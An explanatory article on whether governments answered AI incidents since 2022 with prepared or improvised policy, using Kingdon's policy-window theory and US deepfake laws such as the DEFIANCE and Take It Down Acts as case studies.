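# Prepared and improvised policy responses to AI incidents since 2022

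## AI incidents and the advice to keep proposals ready

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or a person using one, causes harm or public alarm. Governments have faced a series of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, including election calls in a cloned voice and fake sexual images of real people. They sometimes responded with a bill or legal power that already existed, and sometimes started from scratch. This difference matters because people who want AI regulated are often advised to finish a proposal now and hold it until a crisis makes it politically possible. That advice rests on a theory of policy change that is about forty years old and was not developed with AI in mind.

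### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that specialists had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. Much of the disagreement concerns near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal and human rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook of a public archive of reported AI harms, counts near misses as incidents. If a swindler cloned a relative's voice and a bank employee stopped the transfer at the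 last moment, the database would record an incident, while the OECD paper would classify the event as a hazard.

Otherwise the two schemes are similar, and both are broad. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, and reputational harm and disinformation under rights. Both works include deliberate misuse, so a sexual deepfake qualifies even though the software did what its user wanted. Neither has an obvious place for a product launch that frightens people before it has hurt anyone, such as ChatGPT's release or the 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The OECD would at most call these events hazards. Yet they prompted more government activity than most documented harms have. The definition used here includes public alarm because it would otherwise miss some of the largest policy responses of the period.

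AI incidents are far more common than policy responses to them. The OECD uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news from around the world, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the daily count as about ten in one passage and about thirty in another. TIME, using figures from the AI Incident Database, reported that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Some of that growth reflects heavier press coverage. Even so, only a tiny fraction of incidents visibly led to a government response, so harm alone can't explain why governments act.

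Any comparison of response speed also depends on the start date used. Atherton and McGregor date an incident by the event itself or, if that date is unavailable, by the first harm. They use the date of a court filing or news report only when they have neither. This is sensible for an archive but can mislead about how quickly policymakers respond. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot, died in February 2024, but the case became widely known only in October, when his mother sued. Measuring from his death would include eight months in which legislators could hardly have been expected to respond.

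### The forms a response can take

Companies fix products after an incident, and victims go to court. Governments have four main instruments of their own.

A statute binds companies and individuals directly and stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. It is usually the hardest of the four to get. Both Congress and US states pass statutes, though a federal law can override state laws (preemption). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote and can appear within days, but it can rely only on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already grants, and a successor can revoke it with a signature.

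A regulator's ruling is an agency's decision that a law Congress passed years earlier covers a new case. This is quick when the law's wording is broad enough, but a court may later find that it was not. Voluntary commitments, finally, are public promises that companies make to a government, without legal force. They are quick because only the companies have to agree, which is also some reason to doubt that the companies will promise much.

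### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the federal government. Kingdon argued that, in practice, noticing problems, working out options and choosing among them are separate activities that happen in any order, rather than successive steps. An earlier version of the idea appeared in a 1972 model of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon applied this idea to the federal government and described three streams.

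The problem stream is the competition among issues for officials' attention. Officials can seriously attend to very few of the many problems they could worry about, and their choice depends only loosely on how much damage each one does. A disaster or scandal can push an issue up the list, but Kingdon thought that even a major event seldom holds attention unless it confirms a worry people already had (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*).

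In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, academics and interest-group analysts draft solutions, try them out on one another and revise them. Kingdon called this process "softening". A proposal tends to survive it if it looks technically workable, its cost is bearable, the specialists can accept its values, and voters and elected officials seem likely to tolerate it. Softening can take years or decades, often with no particular crisis in view, and a solution may end up attached to a different problem from the one it was drafted for.

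The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, swings in public mood and pressure from organised interests. These give officeholders a motive to act or to refuse.

A policy window is the limited period in which the three streams come together and a measure that politics had blocked can pass. Kingdon called the people who work to bring this about "policy entrepreneurs". They spend time and money pushing a favoured solution toward whatever problem has caught officials' attention. Most windows close before anyone uses them. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) prefers the metaphor of a space launch to that of streams, because streams are hard to separate once they meet, whereas mission control will cancel a launch if a single condition is wrong.

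The case for preparing proposals early is that attention to a problem arrives suddenly and soon moves elsewhere, while a workable and acceptable solution takes years to develop. Anyone who begins drafting when the attention arrives will probably finish after it has gone. In Kingdon's words, which Cairney quotes, once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Policymakers also don't like to dwell on problems they can't solve, so having a solution available helps to keep them interested. On this view, a finished proposal may help keep the window open.

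A draft that no committee lawyer or agency official has seen is also not yet ready in Kingdon's sense, because much of softening is getting other people used to an idea. Cairney notes that governments can instead import a solution that another government has already softened, which in the United States would include one state borrowing another's statute. Cairney adds that entrepreneurs tend to have more influence in smaller systems, where one person may be involved in all three streams. A single determined state legislator is therefore better placed than Kingdon's Washington cases would suggest.

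### Friedman's remark

The best-known version of the advice comes from the economist Milton Friedman's 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like him was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until the politically impossible became politically inevitable.

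This is a stronger claim than Kingdon's. Kingdon allowed that an election or a change of mood could open a window, while Friedman wrote as if only a crisis could. In the same preface, Friedman gave a count that advocates quote less often. Of the fourteen government activities he had called unjustified in the 1962 book, only the peacetime military draft had ended by 1982, even though his ideas had been available throughout an oil shock and a long inflation. This is compatible with his remark, since he claimed that the available ideas shape what is done, not that every one is adopted. But the count is a useful corrective to the stories that usually accompany the advice, which start from a law that passed and trace it back to an earlier proposal, leaving out the proposals that were never adopted.

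Writers on AI policy have taken up the advice, including Whittlestone in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* and gabsherm, who applies Kingdon's ideas directly to AI crises in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*.

### How far the theory can be trusted

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reviews later research that qualifies Kingdon on several points. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a policy window depends largely on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes of the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Signé also cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention on social media led congressional attention when people discussed the economics of AI, but not its ethics. If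 that holds generally, outrage over an incident may influence Congress less than its volume suggests.

Another correction, from Nicole Herweg and colleagues, divides the policy window in two to separate reaching the agenda from adoption. In the first phase, a problem and a solution are combined into a proposal. In the second, politicians bargain over whether to pass it, and vetoes and party numbers matter mostly at this stage. A ready text could plausibly save months in the first phase without helping to overcome a hostile majority in the second.

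The theory may also work least well in crises. Cairney points to research on Britain in which a severe crisis discredited both the old ideas and the people who held them, so the usual demand for softened, feasible proposals no longer applied. Cairney also warns that governments often use a policy window to adopt something vague. An incident may then produce a broad promise whose content still has to be written after attention has faded.

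The most serious worry is that the framework is hard to test. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles applying it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the complaint that such studies lack rigour and define their main terms inconsistently. An analyst can always say that the streams met if a measure passes and that they did not if it fails. The advice to prepare is easier to test than the theory as a whole, because it implies that responses officials write from scratch after an incident should mostly arrive too late or fail to pass. A fair number of quick, successful and lasting improvisations would be evidence against it.

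### How a US bill becomes law

Many of the ready proposals in AI policy are bills in the US Congress, where even a good idea that has the public's attention faces procedural obstacles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *From Bill to Law*, after a member introduces a bill in the House or Senate, the chamber normally refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills never get out of committee. If one does, the full chamber must pass it, the other chamber must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, or both chambers must override a veto by a two-thirds vote.

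A simple majority is generally enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, however, members can debate at length, and ending debate requires a procedure called cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019), cloture usually takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes, and can be followed by up to 30 more hours of consideration. Neither party held 60 seats at any time between 2022 and 2026, so a contested AI bill needed support from both.

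The Senate can avoid the days that cloture takes by using unanimous consent. If no senator objects, it can take a bill out of committee, bring it to the floor and pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* describes such agreements. Because a single objection is enough to stop it, the procedure suits bills that nobody wants to be seen opposing. After a shocking incident, these may include bills that had sat untouched for a year.

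Cairney and Zahariadis observe that American advocates also often attach their favoured solutions to legislation already in progress. A bill that carries other provisions in this way is called a legislative vehicle. The defence authorisation act is a frequent choice because Congress passes one every year. Such departures from the usual process are common, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) cautions that many bills never follow the textbook sequence.

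Finally, bills face a deadline, because any that have not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress expire. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027, so bills still pending in early December 2026 have about a month left. Sponsors may reintroduce an expired bill in the next Congress, often nearly unchanged, but it must restart the legislative process. Reintroduced bills form a stock of proposals. When an incident occurs, a bill on its second or third introduction already has a finished text, known sponsors and some history of negotiation.

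### The incidents

- **November 30, 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **January 21, 2024:** Robocalls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.
- **Late January 2024:** Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X.
- **From February 2024:** The death of Sewell Setzer III, followed by lawsuits over the deaths of other young users, draws attention to companion chatbots.
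- **Late December 2025 to January 2026:** Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generate sexualised images of real people and post them on X.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and limits access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **July 2026:** A security breach involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

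## How to tell a prepared response from an improvised one

A response to an AI incident is prepared if its main text, framework or legal power existed before the triggering incident. The triggering incident is the one that a government names as its reason for acting, or that visibly prompted it to act. A response is improvised if officials or legislators wrote its main content after that incident and because of it. Many responses are mixed, meaning they combine older provisions with new ones.

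A response is fully prepared only if it passes three tests. Under the date test, the text must have existed before the incident. Under the descent test, the provisions a government adopted must have come from that text. Under the use test, the sponsors must have turned to the text because of the incident.

### Date, descent and use

The date test should be applied to the provisions themselves, whichever bill ends up carrying them, because a bill's number and date of introduction can be badly misleading. The bill that became the 2010 US health-care law known as Obamacare began as a few pages on mortgage help for service members, and the Senate then replaced its contents with some 900 pages on health care. A new bill can also contain old text. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes a 1966 traffic-safety law championed by Senator Warren Magnuson,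 chair of the Commerce Committee. Much of its language came from a bill by a junior colleague, Abraham Ribicoff, that had stalled in the same committee. By LegBranch's count, about half of the bills that become law in Congress do so inside another bill, and the Center for Effective Lawmaking reports that this route is now more common than stand-alone passage.

Political scientists have a method for the descent test. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) defined a policy idea narrowly, as statutory wording that sets out what a government, company or citizen can or cannot do. They split the bills of the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 sections and used a computer to find runs of at least ten words shared by two sections. The program extended each run outwards, raising the score for every matching character, lowering it for every mismatch, and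 stopping when there were too many mismatches. This algorithm comes from genetic sequencing and tolerates small edits. The researchers also had to discount boilerplate, such as required reports and spending authorisations, which appears in most bills and reveals little about where a policy came from.

Researchers found that Obamacare contained many provisions from failed bills, including some by Republicans. Its requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time closely matched a section of a June 2009 Senate bill that never left committee, although the matching passages made up less than 60% of either section.

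There are few enough AI measures to compare by eye, but it still makes sense to go section by section and ignore boilerplate. Wording alone doesn't prove whether one bill drew on another, because both may have copied a third text, and a drafter can borrow an idea while rewriting every sentence.

The use test is needed because a bill can predate an incident, pass unchanged after it, and still be unrelated to it. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) gives the usual terms for the difference. "Consequential coupling" means attaching a worked-out solution to a situation that policymakers see as a problem, while "doctrinal coupling" means using a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote a favourite proposal. Only consequential coupling is a response to an incident. Sponsors' own statements are weak evidence of it, since sponsors will cite whatever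 is in the news. A change of pace is better evidence, as when a bill that sat in committee for a year reaches the floor within a week of the incident.

### Degrees of readiness

Suppose an AI voice agent calls thousands of pensioners, poses as their bank and empties their accounts. A government could have any of the following ready.

| What existed beforehand | Invented example | What remains to do |
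|---|---|---|
| A law or power in force | A fraud statute covers calls by machines, and a regulator can fine the company behind the agent | Apply it |
| A law passed but not yet commenced | The legislature has banned undisclosed AI callers, but the ban starts in nine months | Wait, or bring the date forward |
| A complete bill | A senator's bill to ban such calls has sat in committee for a year | Pass it |
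| A framework or commitments without legal text | Phone companies have published rules for labelling AI calls | Turn them into law, then pass it |
| Borrowed clauses | Staff write a new bill but take its definitions and fines from two older ones | Write the rest, then pass it |
| Nothing | Staff start with a blank page | Everything |

Responses in the first four rows count as prepared, those with borrowed clauses are usually mixed, and those in the last row are improvised. The rows are ordered by how much writing is left, which is a poor guide to how soon anything will happen. According to LegBranch, only about 300 of the roughly 10,000 bills in a typical Congress become law. A president could turn a framework into an executive order long before a complete bill passed. A law that has not commenced is also an awkward case, because legislators may feel they have dealt with a problem while its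 victims still have no remedy. The Take It Down Act's duty on platforms had not yet commenced when the Grok images spread.

A framework also gives legislators much less of a head start than it seems to, because they still have to decide whom the law binds, who enforces it and what the penalty is. These are the points they are likely to fight over.

### Hard cases

If a congressional aide finishes a bill on Monday and a company discloses on Thursday a breach from the week before, the bill's classification should depend on what its drafters knew. It is prepared, if only by luck, if nobody had told them about the breach, and improvised if someone had briefed them privately. The Kill Switch Act raises a version of this question for the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach. A bill that is three days old at disclosure has also had no softening, so it can pass the date test without being ready in Kingdon's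 sense.

A response that uses an old power in a new way is harder to classify. Suppose a 1970s statute lets a transport regulator ban "unsafe equipment", and after a crash the regulator applies the phrase to driving software. This is a prepared response because the power and the remedy both existed before the crash, although the new reading is the part a court is most likely to reject. An existing power is not enough by itself, since every lawful executive order rests on one and none could then count as improvised. Where the old law only permits officials to act and they write the duties themselves, the date of those duties should decide whether the response was prepared.

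Some new bills are made of old parts. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon wrote that the stock of policy ideas changes through wholly new elements but "even more by the recombination of previously existing elements". If he is right, a determined search would find a precedent for nearly any clause, and nothing would count as improvised. The test should therefore look at a bill's main provisions, which are its duties, penalties and means of enforcement. The response is prepared if these come mainly from older texts, mixed if old and new provisions are both important, and improvised if only the definitions and boilerplate are old. Careful readers could still disagree about a borderline bill.

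Legislators may also write a bill after one incident, fail to pass it, and still have it available when the next one occurs. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, just after the Taylor Swift images spread, and the bill was available two years later when the Grok images appeared. Whether a response counts as prepared therefore depends on the incident, because the same text can be improvised for one and prepared for the next. Having a proposal ready is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, since some of the proposals ready in any crisis will be failed reactions to the previous one.

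### Ready texts, ready sponsors, ready institutions

A finished text needs people with enough influence to advance it. Ribicoff's traffic-safety bill had twelve Senate cosponsors but stalled until the committee chair adopted its language. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a 2026 memo to people who work on AI policy, stresses this need. It asks every AI organisation to keep a detailed plan for its one to three most likely crises and update it twice a year, and says the plan works best if the organisation already knows the relevant officials and their staff. The *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* series adds that advocates should insist on cosponsors from both parties.

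Institutions take longer to build. A law that requires independent safety tests achieves little if nobody is qualified to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework because the framework depends on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The framework would also override state AI laws, and that could take effect at once, while the institutions would take years to set up. The country might therefore lose its state rules before it had federal ones that worked. Chatham House, a London think tank, tries to avoid this problem by advising governments to enforce ready-made agreements through existing mechanisms where possible.

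Here, "prepared" and "improvised" describe only the text or power. A prepared response may fail because its text was flawed, but also because it lacked a powerful sponsor or a working agency.

### The argument for keeping proposals ready

The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) puts the advice in its plainest form, asking for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that can pass as soon as a window opens. The reasoning behind such advice comes to this:

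1. Policy windows are too short for anyone to draft a measure from scratch.
2. What governments adopt after an incident is therefore mostly what was ready.
3. Ready measures are better than hasty ones.
4. Advocates' drafting makes the difference, and is worth its cost.
5. Therefore advocates should keep proposals ready.

Premise 1 comes from Kingdon, and Chatham House likewise expects that complete improvisation would take too long in an AI crisis. The premise would be doubtful if officials regularly began a measure after an incident and finished it while people still cared, or if windows stayed open for many months. Some windows probably do stay open that long. A reader who replied to the *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* memo pointed out that the New Deal came three and a half years after the crash of 1929. On September 9, 2026, about two months after the OpenAI–Hugging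 Face breach, OpenAI's head of global affairs declared the window open (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Semafor reported that month that three senators, including the majority leader, were still working on the text of an AI safety bill. Lehane has an interest in the matter, and the length of a window has to be measured independently of the outcome, for example by news coverage or the number of hearings.

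Premise 2 does not strictly follow from premise 1, because a government that runs out of time may adopt nothing. Some cases do fit premise 2. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, a global agreement to phase down the refrigerants known as HFCs, for which a US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. But *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history of seven major US financial laws from 1913 to 2020, found that advocates rarely got their ideas through without substantial changes. If AI measures follow that pattern, many will be partly prepared and partly improvised. A series of adopted measures whose main provisions had no earlier source would be stronger evidence against the premise. Finding earlier sources would support it less than it might seem, because legislators introduce so many bills that something relevant nearly always exists. One also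 has to count the proposals that were never adopted, as Friedman did.

Premise 3 is the weakest as it stands, because it contrasts early drafting with rushed passage, and the same text can involve both. *The Coronavirus Bill* (Tierney and King, 2020) warns that emergency laws passed without proper scrutiny are hard to get rid of later. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) says that permanent changes should not be fast-tracked, and that fast-tracked bills should include expiry and review clauses. Both objections are to rushed passage, so they still apply when the draft is old.

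The legal scholar Roberta Romano goes further and treats readiness as part of the problem. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she complains that financial crises produce "off-the-rack solutions" that fit the problem badly. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies and included reforms that people had been advocating for years. This reading is disputed. *Quack Corporate Governance Round II* (2011) records a reply by Robert Prentice and David Spence, who denied that Congress had done substantial harm by acting in haste.

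Advocates worry more about having no answer. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* warns that governments would then waste the opportunity or pick something harmful, such as strict limits on releasing AI models while training continues at full speed. One reader disputed even that example, because they thought such limits would cut investment and so slow training. Which measure is "better" evidently depends on one's goals, so it is fairer to compare measures by whether they addressed the harm that prompted them and whether they survived courts and changes of government. Premise 3 fails if improvised measures do as well on both counts. Some improvisation is probably unavoidable, and *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* cites the view that an event requiring none is probably not a disaster.

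Premise 4 makes a causal claim and a claim about cost. The best figures on the causal claim come from California, where outside groups that write a bill and find a legislator to carry it can be listed as its sponsors. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that sponsored bills made up 40% of those introduced between 1993 and 2014 and over 60% of those that became law. They passed at more than twice the rate of other bills, and the link held when the study compared bills matched on several other characteristics. Groups may still choose bills that were likely to pass anyway. For AI, the causal claim would fail if the texts governments used after incidents came mostly from their own staff, or if officials would have written much the same texts without outside help.

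*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and people who are drafting for a future crisis can't spend that time pushing for something today. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, tried to do both. Its strategy was mainly to get legislation ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis, but it also urged Congress to pass the legislation immediately. A group that drafts for a crisis must also guess which crisis will come. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will lead to a law, and its examples include a close election and a bank merger. An organisation might have to maintain several proposals for years to see one of them used, and the work on the unused proposals should be counted as part of the work of preparing that one.

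## Sexual deepfakes in the United States: older bills and the Taylor Swift images

American lawyers and legislators had spent more than a decade drafting laws on non-consensual sexual images before deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. Two bills that would have covered the fakes were already before Congress, but neither became law. The Senate instead passed the DEFIANCE Act, which four senators introduced after the images appeared, but the House let it expire. The Take It Down Act, which the president signed in May 2025, grew out of an earlier incident involving a Texas schoolgirl.

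### Laws written for real photographs

The oldest provisions concern real pictures that someone, often a former partner, publishes without consent. Only three states treated this as a crime in 2013, according to Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group. She gave the figure in *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from shortly before the Take It Down Act became law, when the count had risen to 49.

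Franks's group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, had a short template for state legislators. Its *Model State Law* makes it an offence to knowingly disclose a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the person had not consented. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to harm, which some states require.

A model civil law, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act*, followed in 2018, with Franks as reporter to the drafting committee. It was meant for states to copy, because only a dozen or so had a specific law letting victims sue. The act covers only actual visual records of a person, such as photographs and videos. Its commentary excludes drawings and paintings on the ground that the harm they do is not a loss of privacy. Deepfakes fit awkwardly into such a law, since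 a fake exposes nothing that the victim had kept private. By January 2024, 48 states had criminal laws on intimate images, but only about a dozen had extended them to computer-generated ones, according to *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent the Fake Explicit Images*, a commentary from the technology-policy think tank ITIF.

Congress was slower, although Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, began proposing a federal crime in 2016 and kept reintroducing the bill, later under the name SHIELD Act. The Senate version, the *SHIELD Act of 2019* (2019), which Kamala Harris introduced with Richard Burr and Amy Klobuchar, would have punished anyone who knowingly distributed private intimate images with reckless disregard for the person's lack of consent. The Internet Association, a trade group for technology companies, urged Congress to pass the SHIELD Act immediately in its *Statement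 On The Introduction Of The SHIELD Act In The House* (2019). Franks blamed the bill's repeated failure on objections from the American Civil Liberties Union and similar groups, and sometimes from Republicans.

IAPP's *SHIELD Act addresses exploitation of private images* (2021) reported that an amendment that year added the SHIELD Act to a bill renewing the Violence Against Women Act. The final law of March 2022 included a right to sue instead of the SHIELD Act's criminal offense.

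The federal law *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* lets victims sue in federal court anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them knowing that they had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether they had. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. The law protects a person "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the image and does not mention fakes. Whether it covers them is unsettled, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The law also offers victims little against platforms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022), courts would probably still apply Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

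Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2022) in the U.S. House of Representatives on December 20, 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. The bill aimed to close the gap for fakes by adding a parallel right to sue over realistic intimate images made or altered with AI "or similar technology". Victims could have claimed the same $150,000, along with punitive damages and whatever the defendant had earned from the image. The bill would also have created a federal crime with a maximum of two years in prison, or ten if the image was likely to disrupt an election or other government business, or to facilitate violence. Labelling the image as fake would not have been a defence. The bill expired within weeks, and Morelle reintroduced it in May 2023.

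### Two schoolgirls and a celebrity

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them and other girls. Chow (2025), in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*, reports that their schools and the social media platforms mostly responded with silence or indifference. Mani and her mother began to campaign for Morelle's bill and appeared with him on January 16, 2024 (Orleans Hub, *Morelle authors legislation to end exploitation from AI-generated pornography*, 2024).

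The Swift images spread about a week later. One post reached a reported 47 million views before X suspended the account, and X then blocked all searches for Swift's name for several days (Sarnoff 2024, *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act*). The White House said it was alarmed and called for legislation.

Members of Congress promoted existing bills. A spokesperson for Morelle hoped the news would "spark momentum" for a bill with criminal and civil penalties. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, put forward the No AI FRAUD Act, which she and four colleagues, including Morelle, had introduced on January 10. It would have given everyone a right to control the use of their voice and likeness, covering far more than sexual images. Robertson (2024), in *Lawmakers propose anti-nonconsensual AI porn bill after Taylor Swift controversy*, warned that powerful people could use it to sue over political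 parody.

Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who cosponsored Morelle's bill, devoted most of his statement to a different bill, the AI Labeling Act, which would have required a visible notice on AI-generated media. VentureBeat pointed out that it was unclear how a notice would stop anyone from making or spreading a sexual deepfake. Kean seems to have applied a solution he already favored to a new problem, though the Mani case, which involved his constituents, had given him good reason to care about the subject.

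### How the DEFIANCE Act appeared within days

On January 30 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the DEFIANCE Act with Klobuchar and two Republicans, Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley. They could move so quickly partly because they were amending an existing law. The *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), as the Congressional Record printed it that day, consists mostly of changes to the 2022 right to sue.

| | 2022 law | DEFIANCE Act as introduced |
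|---|---|---|
| Images | Intimate images, with no mention of fakes | Adds "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing |
| Possible defendants | People who disclose an image | For forgeries, also people who knowingly make one, solicit one, or possess one intending to disclose it |
| Knowledge about consent | Knew, or recklessly disregarded, that there was none | Same |
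| Money | Actual losses or $150,000, plus legal costs | Same |
| Court orders | Can stop further disclosure | Same |
| Time limit for suing | None of its own | Ten years from discovery or from the victim's 18th birthday, whichever is later |
| Privacy in court | Pseudonym | Pseudonym, sealed filings and court control of the images |

The new right to sue people who make a forgery goes well beyond the old law, because it would apply even if they never showed the picture to anyone. Another addition rules out the defence that a label identified the image as fake, as Morelle's bill had already done.

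Some of the drafting may also predate the Swift images. Axios' *Momentum builds for AI deepfake bills* (2025) reported that an advocacy group, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, helped write DEFIANCE, and such groups often have wording already prepared. The bill is still clearly linked to the incident, since the sponsors' summary, *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (Durbin and Graham, 2024), uses the Swift images as its example of the abuse the bill was meant to address.

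Morelle's bill was introduced 13 months before DEFIANCE and covered the same harm. It probably failed more because of its position in Congress than because of its wording. Morelle belonged to the minority party in the House, and ProPublica's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2023) lists 58 cosponsors, 54 of them fellow Democrats. The House Judiciary Committee took no action on the bill. It had no Senate counterpart until Margaret Hassan introduced one in May 2024, four months after DEFIANCE was introduced. DEFIANCE, by contrast, went to a Senate committee that Durbin chaired and on which Graham was the senior Republican.

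The House record supports this explanation. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced DEFIANCE there in March 2024, and LegiScan's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024) shows that it stalled in the same committee as Morelle's bill, so the newer text did no better than the older one.

The bills' wording may have made some difference in the Senate. Morelle's bill combined the right to sue with a new crime, and civil-liberties groups had fought another criminal bill, the SHIELD Act, for years. The DEFIANCE Act only let victims sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that opposed parts of the Take It Down Act, supported DEFIANCE.

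The Senate passed a revised DEFIANCE Act on July 23, 2024. In December, Encode's *Open Letter The DEFIANCE Act* (2024) urged Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. It described the bill as merely clarifying the 2022 right to sue, which was good advocacy but understated the new liability for makers. The House did not vote, so the bill expired in January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it that May, and the Senate passed it again in January 2026, according to Aikey in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*.

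### How the Take It Down Act was written

Elliston's mother, Anna Berry, took the case to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. His staff drafted a bill, which he and Klobuchar introduced in June 2024, about eight months after the Texas incident.

The bill has two main parts, with different histories. One makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent. Franks said the language on real photographs came from the SHIELD Act and, before that, from Speier's 2016 bill. Some of the sponsors had also backed SHIELD. Klobuchar cosponsored it in 2019. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who led Take It Down in the House with Salazar, had sponsored the *SHIELD Act of 2023* (2023), according to LegiScan.

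Cruz's bill creates a separate offence for fakes, with wording that closely resembles Durbin's DEFIANCE bill. Both define a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction "created through the use of software" and end the list of methods with "any other computer-generated or technological means". Cruz's staff may have copied the phrase from Durbin's bill, or they may equally have got it from Franks's group, which had worked with several members of Congress on deepfake wording and had recommended the term "digital forgery".

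The other part requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the victim or someone acting for them. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* noted that neither SHIELD nor DEFIANCE contained anything like this. The closest model is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which has led websites to take down material when a copyright owner complains. That law also lets the person who posted the material contest the removal, sends unresolved disputes to court and penalises false claims. Cruz's bill adopted the notice and removal process but left out these protections.

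The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles enforcement against platforms and can treat a failure to remove images as an unfair or deceptive business practice. This avoided changing Section 230. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that it was "a very novel approach" and that many companies were comfortable with it.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, temporarily held up the bill in mid-2024 over vague language and the breadth of its criminal penalties. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* on Eric Goldman's blog, Booker relented after pressure from victims' families and a few modest changes. In December, congressional leaders added the bill to a large spending deal, which collapsed when Elon Musk and Donald Trump told Republicans to reject it. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 on April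 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The criminal part needed no preparation by platforms, but they had a year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a system for receiving and acting on requests. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, another guest on the podcast, said this duty covers basically the whole internet with a few exceptions. Three months after the signing, the National Association of Attorneys General noted that the FTC had not yet explained how it would enforce the duty.

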